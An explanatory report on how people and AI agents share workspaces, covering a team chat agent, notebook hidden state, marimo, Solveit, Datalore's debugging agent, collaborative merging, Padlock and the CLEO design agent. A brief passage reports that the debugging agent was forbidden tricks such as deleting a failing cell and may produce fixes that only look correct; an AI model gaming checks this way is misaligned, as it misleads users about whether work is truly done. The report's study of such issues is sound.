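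A strict rule against passing on private information also has drawbacks. The developers had separated private conversations from group ones, so the agent could not use in a meeting chat what someone had told it in confidence. One participant pointed out that good program managers act on private information all the time without repeating it. Another doubted that any fixed rule could determine what to share, since even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information they should share widely.

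The agent's memory raised a similar worry. Some teams used a single copy of Team Agent, with one memory, across several chats. Participants feared that it would carry what it learned in a chat of 20 people into one of 1,500. The interviews don't report any case of this happening, but the fear led some participants to move sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats that the agent couldn't read.

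Having access to a document also didn't mean the agent knew what it was for. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it quoted old or speculative notes as if they were settled. One morning, developers found many comments from it about contradictions between documents that were actually successive versions. It also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. A colleague would know from experience not to do these things, but the files didn't include that information.

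### Feeling watched

Several participants felt that the agent was watching them, and one compared it to "big brother". Its coaching function, which sent people private messages about their tone, made this worse. In one case it took a sarcastic joke literally and objected to it. Another participant felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints.

Qadri and colleagues point out that the agent collected and stored data much as the employees' existing email and chat systems did. They attribute the discomfort to the agent's active presence and its persona as a colleague. If they are right, people's sense of being watched is a poor guide to how much a system records, because a silent program could keep the same messages without causing the same discomfort.

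The discomfort still affected the team. One participant had tried for years to encourage candid conversation in the group chat and felt that the agent undermined this. Another suspected that their team was using the chat less. People also learned less about each other from the remaining chat. When someone asked for help and the agent reacted first, colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing with it, so nobody did. The agent's activity misled them about who was working on what, which workspace awareness should make clear.

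Others found the agent useful. It recovered a design document that a technical lead had missed for a month, and it persuaded two people who were filling a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. It also found an obscure bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried.

People forgave the agent more when they felt they had chosen it. Teams that saw it as their own experiment tolerated its mistakes, while a participant who felt that it had been "thrust upon us" resented almost everything it did. The approved list existed so that people could agree to private messages from the agent, but one participant did not remember anyone doing so. Qadri and colleagues suggest that how well such a control works depends on how the administrator sets it up and explains it. Another participant asked the agent to respond less often, and it agreed, but they did not know where in its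 memory the change had been saved, or whether it had been saved at all.

Participants suggested treating the agent like a new employee, who starts with easy tasks and earns more freedom. Qadri and colleagues recommend that approach, along with permissions designed for agents instead of copied from human accounts, and an easy way to undo an agent's actions. They also suggest teams could agree on spaces where no agent is present.

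These findings come from interviews, and nobody measured whether chats became quieter or less candid. The participants work at a company where trying out new AI is normal, and eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less. The agent's developers co-wrote the study, but researchers who had no part in building the agent ran the interviews and analysis, and the developers saw only anonymized quotes and final findings.

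Keeping the AI out of shared spaces also has a drawback. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) considers teams in which each member works with an AI in a private session. Teammates then can't see what a colleague has asked the AI or what it told her, and someone has to fit the separate pieces together afterwards. The paper offers this as a hypothesis with a testable prediction. Under time pressure, people in teams that use AI should communicate less with each other than people in similar teams without it, and more with their own AI.

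## What do notebooks and live programming sessions let both sides share?

In a notebook or live programming session, a person and an agent share a running program that holds the data, as well as the page they would share in a document. Either of them can query the program and see the result almost at once. But the page may not match the program's current state, so if one reads the page while the other queries the program, they can get different answers.

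### Sessions, cells and the kernel

In an interactive session, a programmer types a line of code, and the computer runs it, prints the result, and keeps the values she has created in memory for later lines. If she types `x = 5` and then `x + 1`, she gets 6. A script instead runs from top to bottom, and its values disappear when it finishes.

A computational notebook puts an interactive session on a page made up of cells, some containing code and others explanatory text. When the user runs a code cell, its output (a number, a table or a chart) appears underneath and stays there. A running process called the kernel executes the code and holds the current values of all variables. Jupyter is the most widely used notebook system. *Eliciting Best Practices for Collaboration with Computational Notebooks* (Quaranta, Calefato and Lanubile, 2022) describes a counter in Jupyter that goes up with each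 run, so the number beside a cell shows when it last ran relative to the others.

The user can run cells in any order, and can edit or delete a cell after running it. The page keeps the code and the most recent outputs, but the values are in the kernel, and Jupyter doesn't ensure that the two match.

### What a running program adds to a text file

Suppose a notebook loads a table of 1,000 orders and calculates the average order value. An agent that receives only the code can tell that the notebook reads a file and averages a column, but not how many rows the table has or whether any of the amounts are zero. An agent with access to the kernel can run `(orders["total"] == 0).sum()` and learn that 100 orders have a total of zero, which gives it a reason to ask what those orders are.

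The kernel's contents are usually far too large to fit in the model's input. *Debug Smarter, Not Harder* (Grotov, Borzilov and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason for using an agent, which can run a small piece of code, read the result and decide what to look at next.

The makers of marimo, a Python notebook system, came to a similar view. An early version of their connection for agents offered read-only tools, which they replaced with a command that runs any Python code in the live kernel. They say this lets the agent choose what to examine based on what it finds. Each command runs in a scratchpad, where the agent can use the notebook's variables but anything new it defines disappears afterwards. The resulting product, marimo pair, also lets programming agents such as Claude Code add, remove and run cells.

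marimo argues that agents built to edit files and run tests are a poor fit for data work because they can't reach the values in memory. This overstates the gap a little, since such an agent can write a script that loads the file and prints whatever it needs. But the script has to load the data again, which may take minutes, and it gets a fresh copy instead of the table as it stands after an afternoon of changes.

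When the agent runs a line in an ordinary cell, the person sees the same output that the agent receives. A scratchpad command keeps the page tidy by returning its result to the agent without adding a cell, but the person then has to look in the agent's log to find out what the agent checked.

### An average that is no longer true

The 1,000 orders total $50,000. The notebook has two cells:

```
# Cell 1
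orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")

# Cell 2
mean_order = orders["total"].mean()
mean_order
```

The person runs both cells, and $50.00 appears under cell 2. The agent then finds that 100 of the orders are tests with a value of zero, so it adds a line to cell 1 that drops them and reruns that cell. The total is still $50,000, but there are now 900 orders, so the average is $55.56. Cell 2 still shows $50.00 because nobody has rerun it.

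| Step | `orders` in the kernel | `mean_order` in the kernel | Output under cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person runs cell 1 | 1,000 rows | Not yet defined | None |
| Person runs cell 2 | 1,000 rows | 50.00 | $50.00 |
| Agent edits and runs cell 1 | 900 rows | 50.00 | $50.00 |
| Someone reruns cell 2 | 900 rows | 55.56 | $55.56 |

After the third step, the page shows code that drops the test orders and, below it, an average that still includes them. Researchers call it hidden state when values in the kernel no longer match the code or results on the page. The person reads $50.00. An agent that recalculates the average from `orders` gets 55.56, but one that just reads `mean_order` gets 50.00, because the kernel still holds the value calculated before the test orders were dropped. The person and the agent may then discuss "the average" without realizing they mean different numbers.

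Hidden state can also make a broken notebook look as if it works. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar, 2025) describes a deep-learning tutorial that uses a function called `softmax`. The notebook's text states that it provides the function, but the code for it is missing. The saved notebook still shows valid output, so its author must have run it successfully. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the function staying in the kernel's memory after its code was no longer in the notebook. Anyone who runs the notebook in a new kernel gets an error.

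It is hard to say how often this happens. Nguyen and colleagues tested 42,546 notebooks from GitHub repositories with four or more stars, and about 81.5% failed when run as they were. But the two leading causes were missing data files and missing software packages, and the team judged only about a fifth of the notebooks to be beyond repair. Quaranta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 24% of attempted reruns finished without errors. According to Grotov and colleagues, only 4% of reruns in that research reproduced the original results, though updated packages and random numbers can also change results. Crash counts also miss cases like the orders notebook, where every cell runs without errors but the number is wrong.

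The simplest remedy is to restart the kernel, which clears its memory, and run every cell from top to bottom. This takes seconds for 1,000 orders but is much less attractive when one cell takes an hour.

### Notebooks that rerun themselves

A reactive notebook reruns cells whose inputs have changed, as a spreadsheet does with its formulas. According to marimo's *Running cells*, the software reads the code in each cell without running it and lists the variables that the cell defines and the ones it takes from elsewhere. It uses these lists to link the cells into a graph. If cell 2 uses `orders`, which cell 1 defines, the graph has a link from cell 1 to cell 2. When a cell runs, marimo also runs every cell that depends on it, directly or through other cells.

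In the orders notebook, the agent's edit to cell 1 would therefore trigger cell 2, and the output would change to $55.56 without anyone rerunning it. If a third cell used `mean_order` in a sentence for a report, that sentence would change too. The position of the cells on the page makes no difference.

marimo also lets only one cell define a given variable, so it is always clear which cell a value came from. If the user deletes a cell, marimo removes its variables from memory and either reruns the cells that used them or marks those cells as out of date. In the `softmax` tutorial, this would have exposed the problem as soon as the function's cell was deleted.

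With automatic reruns, a small correction by the agent might restart an hour of calculation or send an email again. marimo therefore offers a lazy mode, which marks dependent cells as stale and leaves the user to run them. In this mode the page would still show $50.00, but marked as out of date. Users can also disable individual cells, which blocks the cells that depend on them.

The graph has a large gap, because marimo doesn't track changes made inside an existing object. Suppose the agent leaves cell 1 alone and adds a new one:

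```
# Cell 3
orders.drop(orders[orders["total"] == 0].index, inplace=True)
```

This deletes the zero-value rows from the existing table. Cell 3 uses `orders` but doesn't define it, so the graph doesn't register that cell 2 is affected. The page goes back to showing $50.00 for a table whose average is $55.56, this time without a stale mark. According to marimo, it is impossible to track such changes reliably in Python. It recommends making them in the cell that defines the variable, as the agent did when it edited cell 1 in the original example, or creating a new variable. The scratchpad carries a similar risk. Any new names a command defines there are temporary, but a command that alters `orders` in place may alter the table that every cell reads.

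A reactive notebook keeps the page consistent with the kernel, but it can't show whether the agent was right to drop the 100 orders. Some of them might have been free replacements that belong in the average. The rerun also overwrites the old average, so a person who was looking elsewhere sees only a plausible $55.56 and has no reason to ask why it changed.

### Solveit: sharing the page, and lending functions

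Solveit uses the same kind of kernel as Jupyter, and its outputs change only when someone reruns the cell. The AI's view of a dialog, Solveit's term for a page, differs from the user's in several ways even apart from the messages the user hides, despite Whitaker's principle that both sides should see the same things.

*A Guide to Solveit Features* describes several ways in which what the user sees can differ from what the AI receives. If the user collapses a section, it disappears from her view but the AI still receives it. If the dialog grows too long for the model, Solveit leaves out the oldest messages, although she can still scroll up and read them. In a long session, the AI could therefore no longer receive the cell that loads a set of orders but still receive the average calculated from them. She can prevent this by pinning a message, which Solveit then always includes. The AI receives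 images that she pastes in, but it receives images linked from a note only if she adds a short tag.

The AI also gets the page but not the whole kernel, so after the agent's edit in the orders example it would read the new loading code alongside the old $50.00. The user can add current values by naming particular variables in the dialog. She can see more of the kernel herself, in a panel that lists every variable's current value and updates as code runs. The panel would show that `orders` had changed, but it would still show `mean_order` as 50.00 because the kernel still holds that value.

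Unlike most chat programs, Solveit lets the user rewrite the AI's replies. If the AI describes the zero-value orders as cancelled, she can change "cancelled" to "test" in the reply. The next time she sends a prompt, the AI receives the corrected text with no record of the edit. Whitaker argues that this works better than telling the AI that it was wrong, because a language model continues the text it is given, and a conversation full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. The argument is plausible, but Whitaker offers no measurements to support it. Editing also means that the dialog no longer shows who wrote what, so a colleague who reads it later may credit the AI with a judgement that the user made.

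The user can also turn her own Python functions into tools for the AI by writing an ampersand and the function's name in a message. For example, if she shares `is_test(order_id)`, which checks whether an order came from the company's test account, the AI can call it on each of the 100 zero-value orders and report which ones are real, without her pasting in any records. Solveit shortens long results before they reach the AI, so she may need to store a full list in a variable or a note.

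Sharing functions one at a time gives the user close control over what the AI can do. However, Solveit also supplies ready-made tools for editing messages and files, and if she turns these on, the AI can change the dialog directly. By default, suggested code waits for her approval, which Solveit's makers defend as a way to preserve people's understanding, but she can relax this default.

### Pointing at a result

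A person usually refers to an analysis by what she can see, such as a spike in a chart, while an agent works on the code that produced it. *Point, Revise, Review* (Gyarmati et al., 2026) describes marimo-lens, an extension to marimo that connects the two. A member of the marimo team co-wrote the paper.

The person marks a point or a rectangle on an output and writes a note, such as "why is this so high?" The extension finds the cell that produced the output and works backwards through marimo's graph, starting with the nearest cells. It collects up to 64 cells and 24,000 characters of code, and reports anything it leaves out. The agent receives the note, the code and, if the capture succeeds, a picture of the output with the mark drawn on it.

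If the person marks the $55.56 and asks why the average went up, the agent gets cell 2 and the cell that loads the orders, including the line that drops the zero-value rows. The agent can propose an answer from these, but it can't tell from the code that the line is new, because it sees only the current version.

While the agent works, it can show which cell it is working on and bring a result into view. When it finishes, it marks the request as addressed, and marimo-lens keeps the person's mark and note so she can reopen the question later. If other changes have altered the chart by then, the old mark may land on a different feature.

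Gyarmati and colleagues demonstrate the tool on open data from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. The analyst marks an unusual concentration of drawings, and the agent finds that 18,094 of the 18,128 drawings from 1925 to 1945 belong to a single project, the Index of American Design. She then marks the peak in 1936 and asks whether a few prolific artists account for it. They don't, since the artist with the most works made only 1.9% of that year's total. The example shows that a mark and a short question can be enough to start a sensible analysis. But it is one analysis with one agent, and Gyarmati and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet established any effect on accuracy, speed or understanding.

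### Giving the agent a copy

The agent in the orders example changed the table the person was using, but it could have worked on a copy. *Evolving the Computational Notebook* (Grotov and Botov, 2025) proposes this as part of the Computational Canvas, a notebook without a fixed column of cells. Users can place cells anywhere on an unlimited surface, like notes on a whiteboard, and put outputs in a different area from the code.

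A user or an agent can create a separate environment, which appears as a colored region. It starts with a copy of everything in the main kernel, and the two then change independently. The agent could drop the 100 orders inside its region and get an average of $55.56, while the main table still had 1,000 rows and an average of $50.00. Both figures would be correct for the data behind them, and the person could compare them before deciding which to use. The region also makes it easy to see which cells the agent used for a given request.

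Copies eventually go out of date too. If the person corrects an order's price in the main table, the agent's copy keeps the old price, and Grotov and Botov describe no way to merge the two. Users can also detach an output from its cell so that later runs don't overwrite it. This lets them compare the result with new ones, but the detached output may not match the current code, and someone has to remember or write down which version of the data it came from.

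The canvas is a plugin for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. Grotov and Botov report no tests with users, so the expected productivity gains are still a prediction.

### What JetBrains learned from a debugging agent

JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, added an agent to Datalore, its online notebook service. When a cell fails, the user can click a button to have the agent fix the error. The agent receives the error message and the notebook's code, but not the outputs. It can then create, edit and run cells until it ends the task itself or reaches a limit of 15 steps or 15 minutes. Its instructions forbid tricks such as deleting the cell that failed. A side panel shows each action with a short explanation.

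Grotov and colleagues compared the agent with Datalore's existing assistant, which reads the code once and proposes a single fix. Both cost little, but the agent used almost three times as many input tokens because each step includes the history of the earlier ones. Two groups of 16 JetBrains employees then spent up to 45 minutes on a data-cleaning task, with each group using one of the systems.

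| Measure | Agent | Single fix |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per error | $0.22 | $0.09 |
| Ability to understand and resolve errors (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.41 |
| Benefits for productivity (1–5) | 4.08 | 4.10 |
| Difficulties in use (1–5, lower is better) | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Standard usability score (0–100) | 72.7 | 72.8 |

The cost comparison is rough because the figure for the single fix came from real customers' errors, while the figure for the agent came from errors that 20 people had made in a hackathon. The agent also solved most errors in one or two steps, so many of them may not have needed an agent. Both systems used older language models (the agent used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023), so their prices and abilities are a poor guide to current tools.

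Participants thought the agent was better at fixing errors but didn't find the system more useful overall. Their comments suggest why. Several lost track of what the agent was doing. One tried to follow the explanations as they appeared, but "the texts fly quite fast", and afterwards had to work out from the notebook what had happened. Another found a leftover cell that the agent had created for its own checks. A third complained that the notebook was "jumpy" and that nothing protected even the cell they were working in. *Don't Step on My Toes* (2024) proposes three levels of protection against such interference in notebooks that several people edit at once.

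The study doesn't show whether the agent's fixes were better. Grotov and colleagues counted an error as resolved if the cell ran without failing, and checked the logs for forbidden tricks. They didn't measure how often the fix dealt with the real cause, and they warn that the agent may sometimes have produced a solution that only looked correct. The design also leaves out mistakes that cause no error message, so the button would never appear for the stale $50.00. One participant said they often needed help when the code ran but didn't do what they wanted.

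### Two people, one kernel

Some of these difficulties arise between people too. Before AI agents could work in notebooks, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2019) studied human partners in *How Data Scientists Use Computational Notebooks for Real-Time Collaboration*. They surveyed 195 data scientists and students, then observed 12 pairs working together remotely. Each pair had four one-hour sessions to build a model that predicted house prices from 80 features.

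In six pairs, the partners shared a notebook, where they could see each other's cursors and edits and all the code ran in a single kernel. The other six pairs worked in individual notebooks and exchanged files or messages. The pairs who shared a notebook had an average prediction error of 0.17, compared with 0.27 for the others (lower is better). With so few pairs, this difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.09). One pair with separate notebooks had an error of 0.48, which accounts for much of the gap, and the most accurate pair, at 0.12, also had separate notebooks. The groups also differed in how they communicated, since three of the pairs who shared a notebook talked by video, while all those with separate notebooks used text chat.

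The effects on how people worked are clearer. Pairs in separate notebooks sent each other at least four times as many pieces of code as pairs who shared one, who rarely needed to because both partners could already see the code. People who shared a notebook also moved more often between stages of the work, such as cleaning data and building models (8.58 times on average, against 5.83). Wang and colleagues report this difference as very reliable, but the averages appear to count partners as independent, which would exaggerate the certainty.

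Sharing changed how pairs divided the work. Four of the six pairs in separate notebooks often wrote code for the same idea in parallel and kept whichever version worked first. One participant didn't consider the duplication a waste of time, because writing the code himself helped him understand his partner's. None of the pairs who shared a notebook worked like this. Three pairs split up the tasks. In another, one partner wrote code while the other contributed ideas and looked things up. In the remaining two, one partner did most of the work and had most of the ideas.

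Wang and colleagues conclude that shared notebooks can make participation less balanced. The final notebooks were about equally unbalanced in both conditions, though. The partner who wrote more contributed about 77% of the cells on average in shared notebooks and 79% when partners worked in separate ones. But a less active partner in a separate notebook was still writing code, even if it didn't make the final version, while one in a shared notebook could end up just watching.

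One participant who fell behind in this way said his teammate was better and faster, and would move on to the next task before he had worked out the last one. "I wish I could have a separate window", he told the researchers, so that he could try the code at his own pace. The JetBrains employees had a similar problem with an even faster partner.

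## What happens when a person and an AI work on the same thing at once?

Suppose the analyst corrects a sentence in her report while the agent is rewriting the paragraph around it. The software has to reconcile the two edits so that she and the agent end up with the same version, which collaborative editors have been able to do since around 1990. The agent also has the much harder job of working out what her correction means for the rest of its task.

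### How editors merge simultaneous changes

An online editor keeps a copy of the document on each user's device and applies that user's typing to it without waiting for the network. The copies can therefore differ for a moment, and the software has to reconcile them. *Collaborative Text Editing with Eg-walker* (Gentle and Kleppmann, 2024) gives a small example. Two users start with the text "Helo". One inserts the missing "l" at position 3 (counting from zero) while the other inserts an exclamation mark at position 4, the end. If the first user's device then inserted the exclamation mark at position 4, it would show "Hell!o".

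Google Docs uses a method called operational transformation, which adjusts an instruction before applying it. The extra "l" has pushed everything after it one place to the right, so the software changes position 4 to 5, and both users see "Hello!". The main alternative, the conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), gives every character a permanent identifier. An instruction refers to a character by its identifier, so it still works if the character has moved. Both methods aim for convergence, meaning that any two copies that have received the same edits contain the same text, even if the edits arrived in a different order.

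Operational transformation slows down when two copies have each changed a lot, because it has to adjust every edit in one copy for every edit in the other. With 1,000 edits on each side, that is about a million adjustments. An agent that works on its own copy for an hour and then merges could easily cause this slowdown. Gentle and Kleppmann tested one real document that took an hour to merge by operational transformation. Their own algorithm, which combines operational transformation with another method, merged it in 24 milliseconds.

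Copies can also converge on unreadable text. Weidner and Kleppmann (2023) point out in *The Art of the Fugue* that if two people insert passages at the same place at the same time, most existing algorithms may mix the passages together. The paper offers an algorithm that prevents this mixing.

Figma uses a simpler rule, which one of its founders explained on the company's blog. For each property of an object on the canvas, such as color or position, Figma's server keeps the last value it receives. If a designer recolors a button while an agent moves it, both changes survive, but if both recolor it, only the change that reaches the server last survives. The text of a label counts as a single property. If a label reads "B" and one user changes it to "AB" while another changes it to "BC", the result is "AB" or "BC" but never "ABC". An agent that rewrites a whole label could therefore undo a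 typo correction that the designer has just made.

### Why merging doesn't keep the agent's plan sensible

Merging rules combine changes to characters and properties without checking whether the result makes sense. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) had up to five AI agents write small web applications together in one document that used a CRDT, with no people editing. No merge failed in 600 runs, half of which had agents working in parallel. But Pugachev inspected 60 of the runs by hand and estimated that 5–10% contained contradictions, such as two agents declaring the same variable. He also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones without reconciling them with that estimate, so the true rate is very uncertain.

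An agent can also keep working from facts that are no longer true. When it reads a file, the text goes into the model's input and stays there, even if someone changes the file later. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) demonstrates this with an online shop. An agent reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping, and then someone lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent says no because it is using what it read earlier, even though the file is correct and all its copies match.

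Liu and colleagues tested this with 40 questions that the agent had to answer from documents in a folder. They put a false fact in a document, waited until the agent had read it, and then restored the true version. All three models answered every question correctly when nothing changed, so any errors came from the stale text.

| What the agent received after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
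|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 40 correct | 15 | 24 |
| An alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A diff, which it had to read before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Updated context from Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Liu and colleagues built Concord, which records the file, and the part of it, that each passage in the model's input came from. When that part changes slightly, Concord replaces the old passage with the new one. After a larger change, it removes the passage and tells the agent to read the file again. Across the three models, this used 46.4% fewer tokens than the diffs did. However, the test suits Concord well, because every change came through a route that it monitors, and the agents only had to answer questions, not edit anything.

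Like Collaborative Gym's notifications, Concord's small updates give the agent the new figure without showing that anyone corrected the old one, so the agent might make the same mistake in the next paragraph.

### Padlock: giving each person a separate area

Collaborators can avoid some conflicts by leaving each other's work alone. Lehmann and colleagues restricted their agents to comments partly because co-writers treat parts of a text as their own and may take an edit as criticism. But an agent in a notebook has to run code, and that code can change data that everyone uses.

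*Don’t Step on My Toes* presents Padlock, an extension for the notebook program JupyterLab. Padlock was designed for human collaborators and lets a user decide who may edit or read a particular cell. Others see a striped background on a cell that she locks against editing. If she stops them from reading it, they see a blurred cell but can still tell that someone is working there.

Locking a cell doesn't protect the data, since a collaborator can write a new cell that changes `orders`. So Padlock also lets users lock a variable. Before running a cell, it checks the code and stops with an error if the code would change a locked variable. Like marimo's, this check probably misses some changes made inside existing objects.

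Padlock's third tool is the parallel cell group, a set of tabs that each keep their own versions of the variables, much like the regions in Grotov and Botov's canvas. Unlike in the canvas, collaborators who agree on a version can mark its tab as the main one, and Padlock then copies its results into the rest of the notebook. They can only choose a whole tab, though one participant in the evaluation wanted to combine cells from several.

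In one evaluation, 14 people each cleaned a set of customer-support tweets with a partner who was really a researcher following a script. While the participant was writing code to remove usernames, the partner ran a command that changed the same column. Thirteen participants could not work out why their code no longer gave the right result, and at least two didn't notice that anything was wrong. Twelve never suspected their partner and searched their own code for the mistake. "I just didn't even think that it could have been the collaborator's code", said one.

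The researchers then explained what had happened, demonstrated Padlock and set a similar task. All 14 participants put their partner's work in a parallel cell, and nobody used the locks. They had just learned that their partner had spoiled their data, so they may have been more cautious than usual. The study also had no AI partner, and people may suspect an AI sooner than they suspect a polite stranger. But the first result casts doubt on the idea that a person will notice an agent's side effects just because the two share a notebook.

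### Study 1: when the agent can't tell who did what

Padlock's participants struggled to work out who had made a given change. Son and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, gave ten designers a first agent that had no way to do this.

The designers gave this agent spoken instructions and clicked on objects to show what they meant. The agent made a plan and worked in cycles. In each cycle, a language model chose from 38 Figma operations, such as drawing a rectangle or changing a font, and the software carried them out on the canvas. Another model compared the canvas before and after to judge whether the plan was complete, and the agent stopped once it was or after ten cycles. Because the comparison didn't record who had changed what, the agent could mistake a designer's deliberate edit for an error to fix.

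Each of the ten designers worked with the agent for 15 minutes on one section of a web page and 25 minutes on a whole page, then was interviewed. From watching the agent's steps, all ten could anticipate what it would do next, and four realized that their own instructions had been unclear. One saw the direction the top of the page was taking and began collecting reference images for the next section while the agent worked.

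Eight designers said that watching the agent made them more aware of how they wanted things done, which gave them natural moments to step in. But designers whose edits the agent reverted or misread then avoided intervening and saved their ideas for the interview. Son and colleagues don't say how many designers this happened to. Six designers also traced their reluctance to earlier experience with other agents, so this agent's mistakes were not the only cause.

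### How CLEO attributes changes

For their second study, Son and colleagues built CLEO (Collaborative Linked Executive Operator). Designers could now stop the agent with a button and give it new spoken instructions while it worked. CLEO also had three new modules, each a language model with its own instructions, for handling the designers' edits.

The change detection module detects changes made while the agent is idle. It compares the current canvas with the canvas at the end of the agent's last run, and attributes every difference to the designer because the agent did nothing in between.

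The attribution module separates the two parties' changes while both are working. It receives the operations the agent requested, their results, and the canvas before and after. Suppose the agent draws a blue button and the designer turns it green. The operation's result records a blue button but the canvas shows a green one, so the module attributes the button to the agent and the color to the designer.

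The plan update module then decides whether the agent should change course. Its instructions are to keep the plan unless the designer's action contradicts the overall aim or shows a fundamental change of direction, and to prioritize anything she has said. If the plan is to build three matching product cards, a green button doesn't contradict it, so the plan stays the same. CLEO also instructs the agent to leave her edits alone unless she asks otherwise, and to skip any part of the plan she has already finished.

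This protects the green button but doesn't settle whether the buttons on the other two cards should be green. She may have wanted one to stand out, or she may have been showing the agent how all three should look. Son and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that agents consider how widely the person means a change to apply. Likewise, if the analyst restored a deleted row, an agent with CLEO's rules would probably leave that row alone but might still delete the next genuine order that looked like a duplicate.

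The attribution module can also be wrong. It works from snapshots and receives less detail about canvas objects nested inside other objects. If one of the agent's operations failed partway, the module could attribute the resulting mismatch to the designer. Son and colleagues report no error rate for the modules. An editor that recorded who made each change as it happened would not need a language model to infer this.

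### Should an agent always keep a person's edit?

CLEO's rule suits visual design, where the designer's preference largely decides what is right, but in programming a person's edit can break the software. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with nine coding models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs for agents to fix.

When an agent reached the relevant code, the test software inserted a small edit, seven lines long on average, with a message that attributed it to the user. Tan and colleagues designed these edits to look plausible but conflict with the task, and checked that a known correct repair would fail if the edit remained. The simulated user could attempt the edit up to three times.

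On average, the share of tasks that the models solved fell by 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped only from 85.2% to 83.3%, while Qwen3-Coder dropped from 57.2% to 40.7%. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third when working alone but eighth with interference. In 63.3% of the failed runs that Tan and colleagues examined, the agent had kept the user's conflicting code.

Keeping that code would be correct under CLEO's rules, but it counts as a failure in SWE-Touch, where automated tests decide the score. A good colleague would point out that the change breaks the program and ask whether the user wants to keep it, but neither approach leaves much room for that. An agent that pointed out the problem, asked the user, and left the edit in place would still fail the tests. The 7.7-point drop therefore measures whether agents finish the task despite a misleading edit, and it may understate how well they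 would work with a real person who could answer them.

People often edit the code themselves. Tan and colleagues analyzed recorded coding sessions and found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of them. That figure doesn't measure how often users edited while the agent was running, or how often their edits conflicted with its work.

### Study 2: what designers did while CLEO worked

Son and colleagues gave CLEO to 12 professional designers with an average of 4.2 years of experience. On the first day, after a warm-up, each designer spent 30 minutes designing a section of a portfolio site to match its existing sections, and 40 minutes designing a startup's web page from scratch. On the second day, they watched clips of their own sessions and explained what they were doing and why.

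The researchers divided the sessions into 255 turns, each lasting from a designer's request until the agent finished. A turn could include a lot of activity by both the designer and the agent. The researchers labeled each turn with everything the designer did during it.

| What the designer did | Turns | Share of all 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 179 | 70.20% |
| Left it alone and did something else (hands-off) | 177 | 69.41% |
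| Worked concurrently with it | 86 | 33.73% |
| Gave it directions or a new task | 68 | 26.67% |
| Stopped it | 7.06% of turns, or 18 | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one turn can fall into several categories. In a single turn, a designer might look up reference images, watch for a while, move a button and then give a spoken instruction. In 54 of the 86 turns with concurrent work, the designer was also hands-off at some point, and in 45 she also gave directions or a new task. In 140 turns, or 55%, designers didn't intervene and only watched, left the agent alone, or did some of each.

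The figure of 33.73% needs careful reading. It doesn't mean that designers spent a third of their time working alongside the agent, since a single edit is enough for a turn to count. Concurrent work also covers five different behaviors:

- editing the same element as the agent
- finishing one of the agent's pending steps while it does another
- demonstrating a change by making it
- copying part of the agent's unfinished output for her own use
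- duplicating the unfinished work and developing the copy separately

In the last two behaviors, the designer leaves the agent's version untouched. Son and colleagues don't break down the 86 turns by behavior, so the designer and the agent may have worked on the same object in far fewer than a third of turns.

### What made designers step in

From the interviews, Son and colleagues identified six triggers, which are the reasons that moved a designer from watching to doing something.

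| Trigger | Share of turns | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's unfinished work gave her a new idea | 4.31% | Concurrent work |
| She wanted to see or use a result early | 14.51% | Concurrent work |
| The work had reached a stage that needed fine adjustments | 9.80% | Concurrent work |
| The agent had interpreted the task differently from what she intended | 10.59% | Concurrent work, directions or stopping the agent |
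| The quality of its work fell too low | 15.29% | Concurrent work, directions or stopping the agent |
| She thought of a new task for it | 15.29% | Directions or stopping the agent |

Because only two of the triggers concern the agent's faults, Son and colleagues argue that people will still have reasons to work alongside agents that make fewer mistakes. The argument is reasonable, but the data give it limited support. New ideas, perhaps the most attractive reason to watch an agent work, were the rarest trigger, at 11 turns. Wanting an early result was much more common, but it depends on the agent being slow. Son and colleagues accept that if an agent finished almost instantly, people might just review the completed work.

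A trigger alone didn't determine what a designer did. Four enabling factors influenced her choice:

- whether she had a sense of what the agent could do on this task
- how important her own work was compared with the agent's
- whether she found it easier to show the change or describe it
- how she expected the agent to respond

Designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do often just watched, even when they saw a problem, because they wanted to see how well it would do.

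### One request traced through the decision model

Son and colleagues combined the triggers and factors into a decision model of a single turn. In an invented example, a designer asks CLEO to build a row of three product cards, then starts choosing photographs for the page.

1. The model first asks whether she knows what the agent can do. She has seen it build cards before, so she does. If she hadn't, she would watch.
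2. It then asks whether her own work matters more than the agent's. She needs to concentrate on the photographs, so she leaves the agent alone.
3. The agent hasn't finished and its task hasn't changed, so the model returns to the question of whose work matters more. Son and colleagues call this the full delegation loop.
4. She finishes choosing the photographs. Her own work now matters less, so she starts watching.
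5. For a while nothing bothers her, and she keeps watching. Then she sees that the gaps between the cards are slightly too wide. This is a trigger, because the work needs fine adjustment.
6. She has nothing else to do, finds dragging a card easier than describing the gap, and expects the agent to leave her edit alone. She moves the cards herself while the agent fills in the text.
7. The agent is still working, so the model returns to the question of whose work matters more.

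Suppose the agent had misunderstood what the cards were for. If the designer still had photographs to choose and thought a spoken correction would be enough, she would tell the agent what to change. If she thought it couldn't do the job at all, she would stop it. Four designers sometimes saw a problem but did nothing, because they had their own work to do and found correcting the agent burdensome.

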